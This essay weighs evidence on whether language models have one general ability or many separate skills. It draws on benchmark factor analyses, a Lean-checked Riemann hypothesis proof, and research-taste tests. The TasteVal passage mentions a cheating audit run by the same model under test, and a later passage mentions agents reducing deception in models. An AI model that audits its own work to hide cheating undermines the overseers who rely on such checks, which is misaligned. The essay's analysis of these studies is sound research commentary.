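Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and programming and pictures have a correlation of 0.4. The method first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which gives the three tests a total variance of 3. It then looks for the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here that sum is

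0.64 × mathematics + 0.54 × programming + 0.54 × pictures.

This first component has a variance of 2.35, or 78% of the total, and all its weights are positive, so a model gets a high value by doing well on everything. The second component, 0.71 × programming − 0.71 × pictures, accounts for 20% of the variance and separates C, which is better with pictures, from B and D, which are better at programming. The last component accounts for the remaining 2%. If the tests had been unrelated, each component would have accounted for a third.

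A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences in scores across many tests. Charles Spearman proposed one for people in 1904, and in human test scores the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. A single dimension accounts for more of the variance in language models' scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

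Ilić and Gignac thought their factor might be better described as achievement than intelligence. It resembled crystallised intelligence, psychologists' term for accumulated knowledge and skill, and they found little sign of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

A general factor doesn't require a general ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that one appears whenever tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose there are 100 independent abilities and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 36, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. The first component of twelve such tests would account for about 63% of the variance, close to the figure for the 591 models. A model with only a large collection of heuristics and special-purpose mechanisms could therefore belong to a population with a strong general factor, as long as many tests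 used the same ones.

### The effects of time and size

Krakauer also looked for changes over time by dividing models released between 2019 and 2025 into four periods and analysing each separately. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation between tests | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
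| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models introduced a second dimension because they gained more on hard problems than on recall. That may be right, but the 64% figure is hardly evidence for it. With four models, even four unrelated tests would produce a first component of roughly 60% on average, and Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it happened before reasoning models arrived. Leading models were also approaching full marks on some of these tests, and when all the scores are high, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

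When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a single growing pool, the first component stayed above 90%. This pool has the opposite problem, because newer models are better at nearly everything, and that alone would make any two tests correlate. Krakauer therefore subtracted each benchmark's average improvement over time, and found that models ahead of the trend on one test tended to be ahead on others too. In a set of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component fell from 90% to 77%, but every pair of tests was still positively correlated.

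In a further analysis, Krakauer removed the general factor itself. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. However, much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. Subtracting something close to the average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so they can't all rise together. Their correlations should average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which is more informative.

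Size is another possible source of the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied models from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for the number of weights. It disappeared when Kearns accounted for size separately. But extra weights may give a model an ability that helps on every test. If they do, removing the effect of size also removes that general ability, so the factor's disappearance doesn't show that the models lacked it.

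### One ability or many investments

In its essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes two explanations for the single large dimension. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many independent abilities that take completely separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want all of the abilities.

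The invented scores in the first table and the components would be the same under either explanation. Model D may have beaten Model A on every test because its developer strengthened something all three tests use, or because the developer bought more mathematics problems, programs and labelled pictures.

Larger collections of real scores have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across its benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for pairs on different subjects, not far below the 0.79 for pairs on the same subject. A shared ability could produce this pattern, but so could a company that improved its models in every subject at a similar pace. Epoch AI also warns that including models from many different years is enough by itself to raise the correlations between benchmarks.

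The essay's evidence for the contingent explanation is the second component in an analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second gave positive weights to office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on agents that carry out tasks. If a single ability determined performance on every benchmark, that work should also have made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics, but at the time it had not.

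Epoch AI rightly treats this as weak evidence, because the second component was barely larger than one would expect in random data, and many of the scores were missing and had to be estimated from similar models. Strong general ability is also compatible with some specialisation. Specialisation has continued on a modest scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Both companies' models were near the top in both subjects.

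The essay proposes a better test using an unusual benchmark that is absent from the training data, to see whether scores on it follow the general factor. If one general ability determines performance on every task, the models that are best overall should also be best at the unusual one. If developers have to improve each skill separately, none will have worked on this one, and the models' ranking on it should be unrelated to their overall ranking. In practice, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would be biased toward them.

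Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this, giving ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. One was Raven's matrices, the pattern test on which the two men with severe aphasia did well. Another was sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, and the third was searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already ruled out. The models' average on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but for the picture version of Raven's matrices the correlation was only 0.09.

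This seems to favour a shared ability that extends to unfamiliar tests but not to reasoning about pictures, but with only ten models the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is about 0.5 to 0.97 for the first correlation and about −0.6 to 0.7 for the second. The tests are also famous, so the training text probably describes them at length, even if the particular items were new. Scores on almost any test also depend on following instructions and keeping track of a long conversation, which better models do more reliably. A correlation would be more convincing if it remained after researchers controlled for those basic skills. Training a model on one subject and testing it on others, as in the fine-tuning experiments, is a more direct way to choose between Epoch's explanations.

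### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Statistics over many models can't show what the best ones can do. The most striking achievement of late 2026 was in the subject where Claude had looked weak about a year earlier.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A smooth formula, Li(x), gives a good estimate of the number of primes up to x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error never grows faster than a constant times √x × log x. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for over 150 years.

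On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalized version for a family of related functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files and running them through two independently written checkers. Neither found an error, and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

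Stored answers can't explain this, because there was no proof to store. Plausible wording without correct reasoning can't either, since Lean would have rejected it. Claude had help from Alpöge, who started from an analogy with a simpler problem that mathematicians had already solved, and guided the work towards it. Claude then did much of the technical part, in areas of number theory that Alpöge did not know well. The argument also builds on published results, so Claude had learned many parts of it from people.

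The proof also passes Steven Byrnes's test that a real departure from the training data can't be immediately clear to any reader. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for mathematicians, with help from AI. The second draft was 265 pages long and still left thirteen intermediate statements unproved in ordinary mathematical terms. The length of the Lean files is a poorer measure of difficulty, since a version of about 76,000 lines followed within a week.

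Claude could still have a special-purpose ability for mathematics, like Deep Blue's for chess, because a proof doesn't test anything outside mathematics. But mathematics is a far larger subject than chess, and this proof required Claude to combine ideas from different parts of it. Claude can evidently do this, at least with a skilled mathematician choosing the direction, whereas small models that had learned two mathematical skills separately often could not use them together. The proof is therefore very strong evidence of flexible ability within mathematics, but we can infer little from it about Claude's judgment elsewhere.

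### Ordinary work at a research group

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked models' output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that there were 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

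In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and again none of the six met the standard for staff. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on this ordinary work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single number.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It could surely have explained what such a limit does, but it didn't connect that knowledge with the odd result. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a graph too crowded to read easily, whereas a staff designer had drawn a simple one.

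These results could come from a model that has strong separate skills but lacks the judgment to coordinate them, or from a generally competent model that doesn't know the house style. A new hire might fail some of the same requirements in the first week and meet them by the third month. François Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of learning suggests a test. An evaluator could give the model an editor's comments on a few tasks and see whether its work improves on the others. If each correction helped only with the task it came from, that would point to separate skills.

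Epoch's choice of tasks also partly explains why no model met the standard. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers drop each task as models master it, models will always fall short on the tasks that remain. The score of 65% is easier to interpret than the failure to reach 100%, though it may reflect success on the easier requirements.

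### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Research taste is the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It seems to be one of the skills most likely to depend on general competence. Two tests from 2026 measured parts of research taste and got very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight research tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The tasks are original and secret, so no model can have memorised solutions. The model being tested proposed one experiment at a time and read the results before proposing the next. A separate coding agent wrote all the code and ran it on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the comparison used the best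 human attempt.

The measure was how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score:

efficiency = expert's computing time / model's computing time.

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's efficiency would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the experts, but how much more is very uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn also used an auditing program built on Opus 5.5 to check every run for cheating, and reviewed by hand whatever it flagged. The program flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions, though the model was in effect checking its own work.

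A narrow pathway might have produced this result. Opus 5.5 used less computing time than an expert does, so it must have had a good sense of which experiments were worth running. Blind trial and error, guided only by the score the model received after each experiment, would have used more computing time than an expert does. But that sense may be specific to AI research, a field that AI companies have strong reasons to train their models in, and the test doesn't show whether it would help in an unrelated field such as archaeology.

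In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge research proposals rather than run experiments. Each of the 92 items paired two AI safety research proposals, and the model had to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only labels they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so Fable 5 was at best slightly better than chance.

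The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Opus 5.5 could learn from the outcome of each experiment, while Fable 5 judged proposals from the text alone. TasteVal scored answers against measured results, whereas TASTE scored them against researchers' opinions. Experienced researchers can all prefer a proposal that would turn out badly, and nobody ran the TASTE proposals to check. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable had given a considered opinion, since the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable had used little reasoning and no web search. A low score on TASTE is therefore better evidence that the model's tastes differ from researchers' than that it has no judgment.

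### Work without a score

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Fable 5.2 on tasks that have no official score. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he says the model is "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls the model jagged because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

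One request was to turn a small keyboard with coloured lights into a game console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on its first try. It probably did not rely on stored answers. General programming skill is enough to explain this, though that skill had to include reading unfamiliar code and inventing games for very limited hardware.

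Two other trials had less to do with programming. In one, when asked to launch a business, Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would warn equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of business students, but he stopped the trial before learning whether Fable could run the business, so the trial is evidence only of planning and research.

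Fable also rebuilt a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was dull, and when he complained, Fable replaced it with a childish game in which the reader rang bells. Its interpretations of poems were confident but didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each fault within minutes of being told, but hadn't found any of them itself.

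One enthusiast, Mollick, ran the trials on tasks he chose, with no comparison group. They are still relevant to the question of narrow pathways, because programming, market research and literary history have little subject matter in common. Fable either learned a very large number of separate skills or has abilities that it uses in all three. Mollick also found the same kinds of faults across the tasks. Most were faults of taste and judgment, whereas earlier models had often invented facts or made simple errors.

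### Whether models excel where answers can be checked

In much of this record, models seem to do best where a program can check the answer. Lean checked the Riemann proof. TasteVal's tasks had scores, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify and give quick feedback. Epoch's staff found models better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

A comparison within AI safety supports the rule more directly, because both tasks are in the same field. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in models, including deception. For deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents could measure whether each idea worked, which Fable 5 could not do when it judged safety proposals in TASTE.

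The literature course also fits, even though no program can grade such a course. Fable made some checks of its own by having other agents compare its claims with the sources. The facts were accurate, but the course fell short in liveliness and interpretation, which those checks could not catch.

Tasks involving pictures are a clear exception. A program can easily check how many mugs a model counted in a picture, yet vision was the weakest area for most leading models in Humanity's First Exam. A model can still fail at a task that is easy to check if it can't take in the question properly.

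Some of the apparent pattern may also come from how people measure AI. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade, so there is far more evidence of success on those. Tasks with checkable answers also usually have clear instructions, while open-ended ones leave some of the user's requirements unstated. A model that did badly on an open-ended task might have done well if someone had spelled them out.

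Where models do better at tasks that can be checked automatically, there are two possible causes. One is that automatic checks make reinforcement learning easier to scale, so developers can give a model far more practice at mathematics than at judging proposals. A model that learned the skill this way should keep it when nobody is checking. The other is that checks help during the task itself, because the model can discard a step that fails and try another. In that case, part of the skill lies in the checking program, and the model would do much worse without it.

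A modified version of TasteVal could separate these causes. The model and the experts would still plan experiments, but they would see only descriptions of what happened, with no scores until the end. If the model kept its lead, it would have learned something about how to do research. If the lead vanished, its advantage would have come from using rapid feedback, which is valuable but helps less in fields where results take years. Repeating the comparison in a subject where little can be checked automatically, such as history, would show whether either advantage extends beyond work that developers can cheaply train models to do.
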